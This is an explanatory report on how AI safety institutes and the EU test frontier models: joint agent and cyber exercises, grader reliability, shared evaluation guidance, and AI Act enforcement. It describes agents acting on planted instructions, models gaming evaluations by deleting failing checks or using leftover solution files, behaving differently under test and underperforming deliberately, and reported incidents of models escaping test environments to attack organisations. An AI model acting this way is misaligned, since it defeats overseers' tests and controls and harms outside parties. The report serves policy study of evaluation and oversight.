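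A "pass" also meant different things in different tasks. The agent had to refuse harmful requests but complete innocent ones safely, so it failed an innocent task if it could not use the tools. In the English tests, such technical failures affected about 30% of the innocent tasks. France's institute therefore recommended a separate pass rate for each kind of situation, and Korea's recommended reporting refusals separately.

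The smaller agent did 8 points better in Farsi than in English on leakage tasks. Canada's reviewers thought this was because it was worse at following planted instructions in Farsi, where they saw many more failed tool calls. They expected agents to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improved.

The institutes also calculated pass rates differently. The common formula divided the number of passes by the total number of tasks. Korea's institute reported that the smaller agent passed 22.41% of the fraud tasks and 18.37% of the leakage tasks in Korean, with an overall rate of 20.39%. Those percentages correspond to 13 passes out of 58 and 9 out of 49, which suggests that the Korean team left out 49 tasks that its reviewers could not classify. For the same results, the common formula gives 22 out of 156, or 14%, which matches the lowest figure for that agent in the main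 report.

Small groups of tasks produced even stranger results. Thirteen of the fraud tasks contained planted instructions, and the larger agent passed all 13 in Swahili. In Japan's figures, what appears to be the same agent passed 31% of them in English and 23% in Japanese. Differences in translated tools or in reviewers' labels are more likely explanations than Swahili making the agent that much safer. The institutes also had only one run per language.

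### How often graders and reviewers disagreed

AI graders are attractive for a common standard because they are cheap and every country could use the same one. In the multilingual exercise, the AI grader's judgments differed from those of human reviewers on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. The disagreement rate was highest in Japanese (18.9%), followed by Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%).

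The most common cause of disagreement was an answer that began with a warning and then helped anyway. One user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked whether it would work for a DNA test. The model explained the practical requirements and suggested consulting a lawyer. The grader accepted this answer because of the warning, but the human reviewer thought it encouraged the test.

A grader can agree with reviewers on most answers and still miss many of the unacceptable ones. Vij and colleagues include Japan's full comparison for 400 answers from one model. Reviewers found 81 of the answers unacceptable, and the grader caught only 41 of those. Because it raised no false alarms, it disagreed with the reviewers about acceptability on just 10% of the answers. Relying on the grader alone would have put the model's rate of acceptable answers at about 90% instead of 80%. For the other model, the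 grader caught 11 of 30 unacceptable answers.

Agents proved harder to grade. Seah and colleagues used two AI graders. The better one's verdicts differed from those of human reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other's on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. Part of the increase over the multilingual exercise may come from a change in procedure. Reviewers in that exercise could see the grader's verdict as they worked, which may have swayed them, so the institutes moved the AI verdicts to a separate sheet for the agent tests.

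The graders were usually too lenient, but sometimes too strict. On English leakage tasks with planted instructions, Japan's institute found that a grader passed one agent 28% of the time, while human reviewers passed it 84% of the time. On innocent leakage tasks, the same grader passed the other agent 72% of the time, compared with 28% for the humans. Such large errors in opposite directions can partly cancel out in an overall average, making it look more accurate than it is, and no single correction factor would fix them.

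Human reviewers are inconsistent too. In the multilingual exercise, Korea's four reviewers often disagreed with one another, and sometimes the same person changed their mind on a second look. Telugu and Farsi each had only one reviewer. In one case, French and English reviewers saw answers with similar content and disagreed about whether the details were specific enough to be dangerous. Before institutes can share a grader, they probably need to agree on verdicts for a set of borderline answers and check the grader against them separately for each language and harm.

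### Which settings changed the cyber results

In the cyber strand, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two open models puzzles in which an agent has to break into a system or decode a file to find a hidden string of text. They used 79 puzzles from the Intercode benchmark and 40 harder, professional-level ones from another benchmark, Cybench. All three started from the same baseline, with ten attempts per puzzle and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and then varied one setting at a time.

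The choice of benchmark affected scores most. In the runs that compared different prompts, the stronger model solved 67.5% of the Intercode puzzles under the standard prompt and 10.5% of those in Cybench. The weaker model solved 56.5% and 8.2%. Two governments could therefore both require a "cyber evaluation" and get results more than 50 points apart for the same model. Changing the instructions made no significant difference. Neither did removing one of the agent's tools, because the agents usually worked around the loss, for example by running Python from the command line.

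When the institutes raised temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, from 0.55 to 1.15 on Intercode, the stronger model tried far more varied actions but its average score fell by about 39%. The weaker model hardly changed, possibly because its other settings already limited the randomness. Seah and colleagues attribute the decline to the wrong model in their list of key findings. Readers can spot the error only because the paper also includes the detailed analysis, which is a small reason to report more than headline results.

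Repeated attempts mattered a good deal. The stronger model solved 49% of the Intercode puzzles on some attempts but not others, and the weaker model did the same on 57%. The uncertainty in the success rates shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so about five attempts is a rough minimum for a future protocol. By that standard, the single runs in the leakage and fraud tests seem too few.

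Doubling the budget to 5 million tokens brought almost no improvement. These two models had gained most of the benefit of extra tokens before 1 million. The British institute has since found that better models gain a lot from budgets of up to 50 million tokens. An international standard based on the 2025 exercise might have set a budget that was sensible at the time but led evaluators to badly understate the capabilities of the next generation. Seah and colleagues anticipated this problem and advised evaluators to find the point of diminishing returns with a comparable model before each test.

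Some failures were caused by faults in the tests. The instructions for one puzzle named a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", and this mistake alone ruined four out of ten attempts. Another puzzle required the agents to download a file that the test environment could not reach, and both models failed all ten times. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 13% of the stronger model's failed runs and 40% of the weaker one's. The agents could sometimes work around the problems, so they did not necessarily cause all of these failures. But if countries had shared this protocol, bugs included, they would all have reported the same misleadingly low score.

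### Who decided the protocol

The institutes agreed on their protocols quickly and finished three exercises in about nine months, less time than the OECD needs for one chemical guideline. They also learned from one round to the next, for example by adding a second AI grader. They were this fast largely because they let one institute make most of the decisions. Singapore's institute wrote the reviewers' guides for the multilingual test and the leakage and fraud test, ran the main tests on its own platform and led the analysis. The other institutes discussed definitions, translated, reviewed answers and sometimes ran variations.

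Adan and colleagues reviewed the published records of each member's role and found that the lead institutes ran the models in every exercise. Kenya and Canada have no documented runs. Kenya wrote its own fraud tasks, but Singapore ran them and scored them with its own instruments. The AI graders were also least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili, and the institutes best placed to notice this had little control over the grading. The records may leave out some of the participants' work, and they do not show whether Canada and Kenya wanted a larger role. But they suggest that a country can help write a common test without being able to repeat it.

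This arrangement provides little evidence about mutual recognition, because no country had to accept an unwelcome result from another country's laboratory. The institutes also hardly checked whether one laboratory could reproduce another's results, as the OECD requires for chemical tests. In the multilingual exercise, Japan and Australia each ran one language independently, with slightly different computing set-ups. The cyber strand came closer to such a check, since three institutes matched their baselines, but they divided up the variations and pooled the results for analysis.

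The exercises have since become smaller. The United States did not take part in the third one, and Adan and colleagues found no further exercise by the whole Network up to October 2026. Singapore and Korea continued as a pair and published *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* in June 2026. It follows up the finding that agents can mishandle sensitive data even when nobody is attacking them. It covers 12 routine tasks, such as setting up a new employee, and five types of leakage risk, including failure to recognise that a password is sensitive or that a message is going outside the company. The two institutes combined scenarios, tools and scoring criteria that each had developed. Writing a protocol this way is more equal, but would probably be slow with ten members.

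None of the Network's exercises covered biological weapons or loss of control. The institutes mostly chose harms for which public test sets already existed, which are easier to share than questions about making a virus. Many of the models were freely available, and the named ones are now far behind the leading systems, so their scores are of almost no use for judging current risks. The institutes also never agreed on a threshold, so they could report that an agent handled 46% of the tasks safely but had no common view on whether a government should let a company release it.

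## The International Network's common guidance for evaluators

Singapore's institute had written most of the protocol for the joint tests, and nobody outside the exercises had any reason to use it. To influence other evaluators, the institutes needed written guidance. They published their first in July 2026, after changing their Network's name and stated purpose.

### From safety to measurement

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments signed a statement of intent to cooperate on "AI safety science", and Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, announced the Network. Italy and Germany had signed the statement and were possible members. In September, the US government gave the last place to Kenya instead, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France,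 Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The Network's members first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety. ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) lists three subjects for the launch: the risks of synthetic content, the testing of foundation models, and risk assessment for advanced systems. The EU's AI Office and Britain coordinated a joint statement on risk assessment. The European Commission hoped that a shared understanding of methods would eventually let the members' tests complement one another.

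In early December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributes the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. It links measurement to public trust, and trust to adoption, jobs and business growth, but mentions "safety" only in the group's old name.

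NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) gives the US government's own reasons for taking part in the network. The government wanted technical practices that promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence".

Journalists focused on the removal of "Safety" from the Network's name. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, called the Network the "latest" to drop the word because two of its leading members already had. The British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in February 2025, a change that BABL AI's *International AI Safety Coalition Renames Itself to Emphasize AI Evaluation Science* connects with a sharper focus on national security. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June.

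Observers disagreed about how much the American name change meant. Whitford (2025) expected the institute's work to change little and attributed the new name to Republicans, who associated "safety" with burdensome regulation. Carvao (2025) saw a real shift in priorities, away from long-term risk and public accountability and towards innovation, speed and global competition. The National (2026) reported that NIST has since also dropped "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Consortium, partly to carry out President Trump's AI action plan.

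The Network's later publications fit Whitford's view of method and Carvao's view of purpose. Most of the technical advice would be just as useful to an evaluator testing for dangerous abilities. But risk assessment was one of three subjects at the launch, and by February 2026 the members could not say whether evaluations should use risk models at all.

Britain became the Network's coordinator at the San Diego meeting. UK AISI described the job for 2026 as leading the effort to turn members' discussions into detailed guidance.

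### Eight agreed points and five open questions

The members published the results of the San Diego talks in February 2026, in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed that evaluators should:

1. decide what an evaluation is for before they design or run it
2. explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work
3. choose between measuring a model's best performance and its performance in expected use, and set up the test to match
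4. check the quality of the design and the results, for example by reading transcripts, even when resources are short
5. describe each evaluation separately, including the elicitation
6. make the main findings clear to non-specialists
7. strengthen validity, for example with estimates of uncertainty and realistic tools
8. consider different languages and cultures

These eight rules are sound, but none of them concerns a particular harm, so two institutes could follow them all and still run entirely different tests for biological weapons. NIST described the agreement more cautiously than the British did, calling the consensus "preliminary" and presenting it as covering only automated evaluations.

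Discussions with AI companies left five questions open. Members had not settled whether evaluations should use risk models, what evaluators should do first when money and time are short, or which details they should keep secret. They also had not agreed on how flexible a reporting template should be, or on how to test whole AI systems as well as models.

A standard organised by harm depends heavily on the question about risk models. For example, the two cyberattack benchmarks in the 2025 joint test gave very different scores for the same model. A policy body choosing between them would need a risk model that specified which attack it was worried about. The easier puzzles might be relevant to an amateur breaking into badly defended small firms, and the harder ones to a professional team attacking a bank. The risk model would also set out what the attackers could already do without AI, and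 therefore how worrying a given score should be.

UK AISI reported an objection from the meeting that evaluations do not always measure risk. Someone who runs a public benchmark may only want to know how well a model performs, and a company choosing a model to summarise contracts does not need to know how its choice could lead to catastrophe. Some evaluations can therefore do without a risk model, but evaluators who draw conclusions about harm still need one. The EU's AI Office seems to agree, since it has hired the consultancy Technopolis Group to develop risk models and matching evaluations for enforcing the AI Act.

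### The best practice document of July 2026

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The document builds on NIST's draft guidance and is for third-party evaluators, meaning testers other than the model's developer. It covers automated evaluations, in which a program or another language model grades the answers, and assumes the evaluator is using an existing test.

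Evaluators start with their objective, because comparing two models requires a different test from assessing whether one could help hackers. They then define the ability they want to measure, state what the definition excludes, and measure each component of the ability separately. The joint tests had not always separated ability from caution.

The next step is to survey public benchmarks. Many come ready to run in Inspect or in Moonshot, a similar package from Singapore. Evaluators should record what each benchmark claims to measure, read some of the questions, and check how difficult, numerous and varied they are and how likely the model is to have seen them in training. Human scores are a useful baseline, since nobody can tell whether 10% is a good result without one.

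If a benchmark measures only something related to an ability, and not the ability itself, the institutes ask for evidence of the connection. They list "threat models" as one source of that evidence, which is the closest they come to answering their own question about risk models. They also warn that evaluators who want to automate their tests may end up measuring whatever a machine can score easily.

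The institutes distinguish between how a model produces its answers and how the evaluator scores them. Evaluators should score every model in a comparison the same way. The prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance, because a prompt that suits one model may work badly on another. Evaluators can count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, or average the results across attempts, as long as the method fits what they want to measure and they document it.

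The scoring rule applies to comparisons between models, versions or dates, but not between evaluators. The two institutes in the earlier invented example could both have followed the Network's guidance and still reached opposite verdicts, although better documentation would let a reader see why.

The advice on elicitation is the most specific. Evaluators usually try several prompts and settings, and the Network says that one of the most common and consequential mistakes is to choose among them using the same questions that produce the final score. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 equally good prompts on 100 questions, and the model has an independent 50% chance of answering each question correctly. The best of the 20 scores will, by luck, be about 59% on average.

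To prevent this, evaluators should divide the questions into three separate sets:

- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five items, for getting to know the model's behaviour
- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items, for choosing prompts and settings
- an evaluation set, typically the remaining 20–30%, which nobody looks at until the tuning is finished

The split leaves few items in the final set when a benchmark is small. The joint cyber test used 40 puzzles from Cybench, so a final set of 20% would contain only eight. If a model solved four of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 22% to 78%, too wide for most decisions. The institutes call the percentages a rule of thumb and recommend calculating how many items a test needs. Difficult agent tasks are expensive to write, so there may not be enough of them for both sets.

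Evaluators should also report the settings that affect the answers, such as temperature and how much reasoning the model does before it responds. They may test with the developer's safeguards on or off if they justify the choice. The company that hosts a model can also affect the results, because some hosts run a compressed version that performs worse.

Before a full run, evaluators should try the test on a small part of the data. They should keep complete logs, record the exact versions of the model and the code, and read transcripts to find faults. A model may get a high score by finding the answers online, deleting a check that its program fails, or using a solution file that someone left in the test environment. It may also behave differently if the prompt contains signs of a test, even when it never mentions them. To catch badly hosted models, the institutes suggest comparing early results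 with published scores, including the developer's own, and investigating any large gap. This helps find faults, but evaluators who look for errors only when the developer's figure is higher will bias their results towards the developer's.

### What the guidance leaves out

The Network excludes most of the methods that evaluators need for severe harms. It also leaves out how to build a new evaluation.

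| Outside the guidance | Where the gap matters |
|---|---|
| Red teaming and other tests of safeguards | Any misuse in which someone tries to get round the developer's protections |
| Agent tests | Cyberattack, and data leaks by assistants with access to private files |
| Propensity evaluations | Loss of control, which depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do |
| Expert assessment | Specialised answers that only a professional can judge, such as advice on handling a virus |
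| Uplift studies | Biological weapons, where high written scores may not mean success in a laboratory |
| Interpretation of results | Every harm, since a score alone does not show whether a model is safe to release |

The institutes say they started with automated tests because new third-party evaluators will probably run these first. They advise combining these tests with other methods, some of which they may cover in later documents. They say much of the advice still applies to agents, and refer readers to guides on agents by NIST and others. For uplift studies, they refer readers to RAND.

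This is a sensible place to begin, and probably also the easiest place to agree. The guidance sets out a common way to run one type of test, but not which type suits which harm. An evaluator could follow every step and produce a careful score on a set of virology questions without learning whether those questions are a good test for biological weapons risk or what score should cause alarm.

### Notes from Singapore, Canada and France

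Three institutes also took up open questions from February in their own notes, which are not agreed Network texts.

Singapore AI Safety Institute's note *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) covers the complete products people use, including their filters, tools and company data. It gives the example of invented facts. A general model might make up a historical event, a customer-service chatbot might make up a refund policy, and an agent might pay out the wrong refund. Evaluators can learn little about the last two from a good score on a public benchmark. The institute therefore wants them to copy the real tools and filters, use realistic tasks, and examine the steps an agent took as well as the outcome.

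The note advises evaluators to identify failures that are unacceptable however well the system does overall, and to compare the system with its earlier versions, with people or with similar products. It sets no universal pass mark. The institute acknowledges that results are hard to compare across deployments and calls for shared reporting standards. Comparability is a problem for any international standard, because tailoring a test to a bank's chatbot makes its result less informative about a hospital's.

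In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI Safety Institute asks evaluators to be open by default and to report at least the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. It also asks for confidence intervals in almost every case. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of about 74% to 89%, so a second model's score of 87 may not show that it is better. Comparing the two models question by question could give a more precise answer, which is another reason to share detailed records.

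Evaluators should withhold dangerous questions and answers, working methods for bypassing safeguards, and a large share of any test set that developers might train on. The Canadian AI Safety Institute proposes giving different levels of detail to the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer. It suggests that the Network's members could keep the secret test sets and receive sensitive findings. A public standard could not fill this role, which matters most for harms such as biological weapons, where outsiders can check the least.

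France's evaluation institute, INESIA, considered what to do when time, computing power, access and expertise are limited. According to the summary in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it advises evaluators to first identify the decision their work will inform and the results that would change that decision. They should then start with light tests and go deeper if they see a signal. This saves money when looking for common faults, but a light test will probably miss rare ones.

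None of the three notes settles whether evaluations should use risk models. The Canadian note refers to a fourth post, by the safety unit of the EU's AI Office, about which risks an evaluator is testing a model for. UK AISI's July list of the members' publications does not include that post.

The members plan to write further guidance, particularly on agents. They already have data from their 2025 exercise, but they will have to agree on how to measure an agent's reliability, what software to build around the model, and how to isolate the test environment. The Network said it left agents out of its first document because they raise these three additional problems.

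## The European Union's rules for testing four systemic risks

The International Network's guidance is voluntary, but developers that offer the most advanced general-purpose models in the European Union have a legal duty to evaluate them. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act places this duty on providers of models "with systemic risk", meaning a risk that comes specifically from the most advanced capabilities and could do damage across the EU's market or society. The Act presumes that a model falls into this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

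The Act does not specify the tests, but developers can find more detail in the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Independent experts drafted its Safety and Security chapter over nine months, with comments from companies and civil society, and the Commission published the result in July 2025. The Commission regards the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, but the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

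### Four named risks and a search for others

Developers that follow the chapter must always assess four "specified systemic risks":

- CBRN attacks or accidents, including cases where a model makes weapons much easier to obtain or much more destructive
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example on critical infrastructure
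- harmful manipulation, the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or high-stakes decision-makers

These definitions affect which evidence is relevant. In their experiments, Akbulut and colleagues measured whether a model could change one person's mind in a conversation. A developer would need a further argument to conclude from that result that a model could manipulate an electorate or a minister.

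Developers must also look for other systemic risks, starting from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include privacy, discrimination, concentration of power and "non-human welfare". Developers must also consider information from the AI Office, its Scientific Panel and any initiative the AI Office endorses for this purpose. The Code names the International Network as an initiative the AI Office could endorse, in which case the Network's findings could influence companies more than its guidance does.

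A risk from this wider list counts as systemic if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. A privacy leak that an older chatbot could just as easily cause would probably fail the first condition. The developer judges whether a risk meets these conditions, so two companies with similar models could test for different additional risks, or for none.

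### What Appendix 3 requires of a test

Appendix 3 requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Paskov and colleagues proposed the same three criteria in 2024, along with portability, which the Code leaves out. The Code sets no minimum sample size, but it gives examples of how a developer can meet the three it requires, such as documenting how the test environment differs from the real world or sharing its data and code with the AI Office.

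Elicitation must be at least "state of the art". Developers have to minimise the risk that a test understates what the model can do, including when the model deliberately performs badly. They must be at least as good at elicitation as the people who might misuse the model, and must test it with tools and software at least equal to those that ordinary customers are likely to use with it.

The Code defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice, so the requirement becomes stricter as methods improve, without anyone amending the text. A fixed token budget would have become outdated, as the one in the 2025 joint cyber test did. But a company has to decide for itself what the state of the art is, at least until the AI Office challenges its judgment. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks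 from advanced AI, compared eight developers' published practices with this part of the Code. It recorded practices including flexible token limits in cyber tests and five attempts per task in some CBRN tests, though the Code doesn't specify whether five is enough.

Outside evaluators must also test the model for each systemic risk. They need expertise in both AI testing and the type of harm, and cannot depend on the developer financially or operationally. The developer must give them adequate access, which may include the model's internal activations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. It must also give them enough time, which the Code suggests is at least 20 business days for most tests.

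A developer may go without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when it cannot find qualified ones after an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second is when its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. This exception is useful for smaller versions of existing models, but a company releasing its most capable model yet would rarely qualify.

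Terms such as "adequate" and "qualified" still need interpretation. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office has held on the subject.

### From an attack scenario to a release decision

Cyber offence illustrates how the Code divides decisions between the rules and the developer.

| Step | Prescribed by the Code | Chosen by the developer |
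|---|---|---|
| Risk | Cyber offence is compulsory | Which further risks to assess |
| Scenarios | An appropriate number, in appropriate detail | The attacker, the target and the method |
| Test | State-of-the-art methods, including some open-ended testing | The type of test, the tasks and the sample size |
| Elicitation | At least as good as the attacker's | The prompts, tools, attempts and token budget |
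| Estimate | Probability and severity of harm | Words, scores or numbers |
| Threshold | Measurable tiers based on capabilities, at least one of them not yet reached | Where each tier begins, and the safety margin |
| Decision | No release if the risk is unacceptable | Whether the risk is acceptable |
| Report | Methods, relevant results and sample answers | How to justify the decision |

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that is good at finding software flaws. In the developer's main scenario, a criminal gang with modest skills uses the model to break into hospital networks. A rival developer might instead choose a scenario in which a government-backed team attacks a power grid. Either scenario could satisfy the Code, but the two require different test tasks.

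The developer gathers background information, perhaps from records of past attacks, and then picks its tests. The Code lists benchmarks, red teaming, uplift studies and simulations as possible methods but does not assign any of them to cyberattack. The elicitation rule is more demanding, and a test that allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task would not meet it if the gang could afford 50 million. UK AISI's tests of token budgets suggest that the difference could change the result a lot.

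The same rule could determine how many attempts to allow, on which the two institutes in the earlier example differed. But the rule would lead two developers to the same protocol only if they assumed the same attacker, and the Code doesn't specify one for misuse. It does specify one for model theft: about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to EUR 1 million. A similar profile for people who misuse models would make companies' cyber tests easier to compare.

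After testing, the developer models how the measured ability could lead to real damage and estimates how likely and how severe that damage would be. The estimate can be a word such as "moderate" or a range of probabilities paired with a range of losses in euros. The developer then compares the model with tiers it has defined itself, as companies already do in their safety frameworks. One tier might begin when a model can complete a simulated attack on a company's network without human help. The developer adds a margin for weak elicitation and other errors, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer must take steps such as withholding or restricting the model, and must also add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

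The AI Office doesn't have to approve the release. It normally receives a "Model Report" by the time the model goes on the market, although a developer acting in good faith can send an interim version and complete it up to 15 business days later. The report explains how the developer ran and scored each relevant evaluation and how it elicited the model's capabilities. It also includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation.

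Five samples help people understand a test but are too few to expose its faults reliably, though the AI Office can ask for many more. In the joint cyber exercise, 13% of the stronger model's failed runs showed signs of a technical problem. At that rate, five random runs would have only about a 50% chance of including one such run (1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50).

The Code specifies part of the list of harms and much of the form of the report, which are two of the six layers of agreement that a standard could cover. It also requires a risk model and a threshold, but lets each company write its own. This makes a developer's reasoning easier to inspect, but two companies' results are still hard to compare.

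### The AI Office's own tests

The AI Office can also evaluate models itself, and it has hired contractors to help. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, the tender was worth EUR 9,080,000 and had six lots, five of them for particular risks. The budget is less than half of what the OECD estimates it costs to test one new pesticide ingredient. Four of the five risks match those specified in the Code. The fifth lot is for "sociotechnical risks", so the AI Office is preparing to test an area that developers may leave out.

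Contractors hold workshops with the AI Office on each of the five risks to produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds, and then develop new evaluation tools, according to the tender notice in AuftragSelect's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The AI Office will therefore have its own answers to the questions that the Code leaves to companies. The Commission will keep the new tools private, which should stop developers from training on them. Other governments could use the tools only if the Commission chose to share them.

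The research organisation FAR.AI leads the group that won the CBRN lot. In its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, it promises threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models. The other members include SaferAI, GovAI, Nemesys Insights and SecureBio, which is developing the biological tests (SecureBio, 2026). SecureBio also has a contract for biological evaluations with the US government's testing centre. Sharing specialists might bring EU and US methods closer together even without a formal agreement. Neither the AI Office nor its contractors, which also include the Technopolis Group, appear to have published a finished test or threshold.

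### Signatories, objections and missing standards

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must find other ways to show that it meets the AI Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show their compliance in other ways.

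The Commission promises companies that sign the Code less paperwork and more legal certainty. The signatories have also formed a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the Code consistently. These companies are its members, whereas the taskforce that Paskov and colleagues proposed would have consisted of independent researchers.

In July 2025, Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the company would not sign the Code because it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Commission responds that the Code is optional and that signing it increases certainty. This only partly answers the objection, because a company that doesn't sign has no equally detailed text to follow.

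The Decision Magazine reports that other companies, including Airbus and Mercedes-Benz, have warned that the Act's demands could make Europe less competitive in advanced AI. This is a weaker argument against the safety chapter than against the Act as a whole. The experts who chaired the drafting wrote the chapter on the assumption that it would apply to only 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The chapter also lets smaller companies simplify their reports.

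The chairs accepted part of the concern about scope. They warned that hundreds of models might exceed the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise it or find a quick way for companies to contest their classification. They also wanted the chapter reviewed regularly, such as every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases.

Google signed the Code, but its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that some requirements could slow approvals or expose trade secrets. The Code allows companies to remove sensitive commercial information from the summaries they publish, so they don't have to reveal their methods to competitors. The AI Office gets the full Model Report, apart from anything that national security law requires the company to remove. It must keep the report confidential, but companies still have to trust its security.

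A formal European standard could eventually replace much of the Code. Under the Act, providers may rely on a code of practice until the EU publishes a "harmonised standard", a technical text from a recognised European standards body. Companies that followed such a standard would be legally presumed to comply with the duties it covered. No such standard appears to exist yet for models with systemic risk. The Code mentions only that signatories may be able to rely on international standards that cover the same subjects. Its chairs hoped that the chapter could become a starting point for global standards.

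### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models and fine a provider up to 3% of its yearly sales. Refusing a request for information or blocking an evaluation can by itself lead to a fine, according to Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer quoted by The Next Web. Before these powers took effect, the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months until the company agreed in June 2026.

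A regulation in force since 10 August sets out how evaluations work. Its text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), lets the Commission demand access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the infrastructure it runs on. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators did. When appointing outside experts, it must consider whether they have had a contract with the developer or any other provider in the previous twelve months. These rules give the AI Office much better access than most safety institutes can get by agreement.

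Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer and adviser to the Irish government, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office could not keep models off the European market and could at most impose fines. This seems to be wrong. Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, according to the AI Office's tender notice in lrvalstybe.lt's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The new regulation also allows urgent interim measures, such as preventing a model's release, before formal proceedings begin. Scannell's other point, that a ban may achieve little if people can still get the model online, is harder to answer.

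Staffing may limit the AI Office more than the law does. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that just over 40 people work in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. The Code's chairs had called for 100. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office, and the Commission has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

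The Commission first used its new powers in late August, when it sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, later said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring how people use models. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that the security questions included whether companies run models in environments the models cannot escape. The Code also covers all three subjects, so the answers could show how seriously signatories take their commitments.

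Two incidents made the question about containment urgent. In July, OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. Constantin, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), writes that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

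The Commission may open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to Bloomberg's sources, as summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

### Whether the duty covers unreleased models

Both incidents happened during testing, which might put them outside the Act. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis, bases this argument on three definitions. A "general-purpose AI model" excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A "provider" is someone who places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time for distribution or use. On this reading, a developer has no duty to evaluate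 a model it has never released, even a dangerous one.

Opponents of this reading point out that the Act's separate exemption for research, testing and development doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the law cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. This is a good reason not to treat an attack on another company's servers as research. It is less clear that a developer would therefore have to carry out a full evaluation beforehand, when it still expected the model to stay inside the test environment.

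The Commission made the broader argument to MLex that internal use of a model might itself count as placing it on the market, and said it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He thought the Act would need updating if the exemption turned out to cover such cases.

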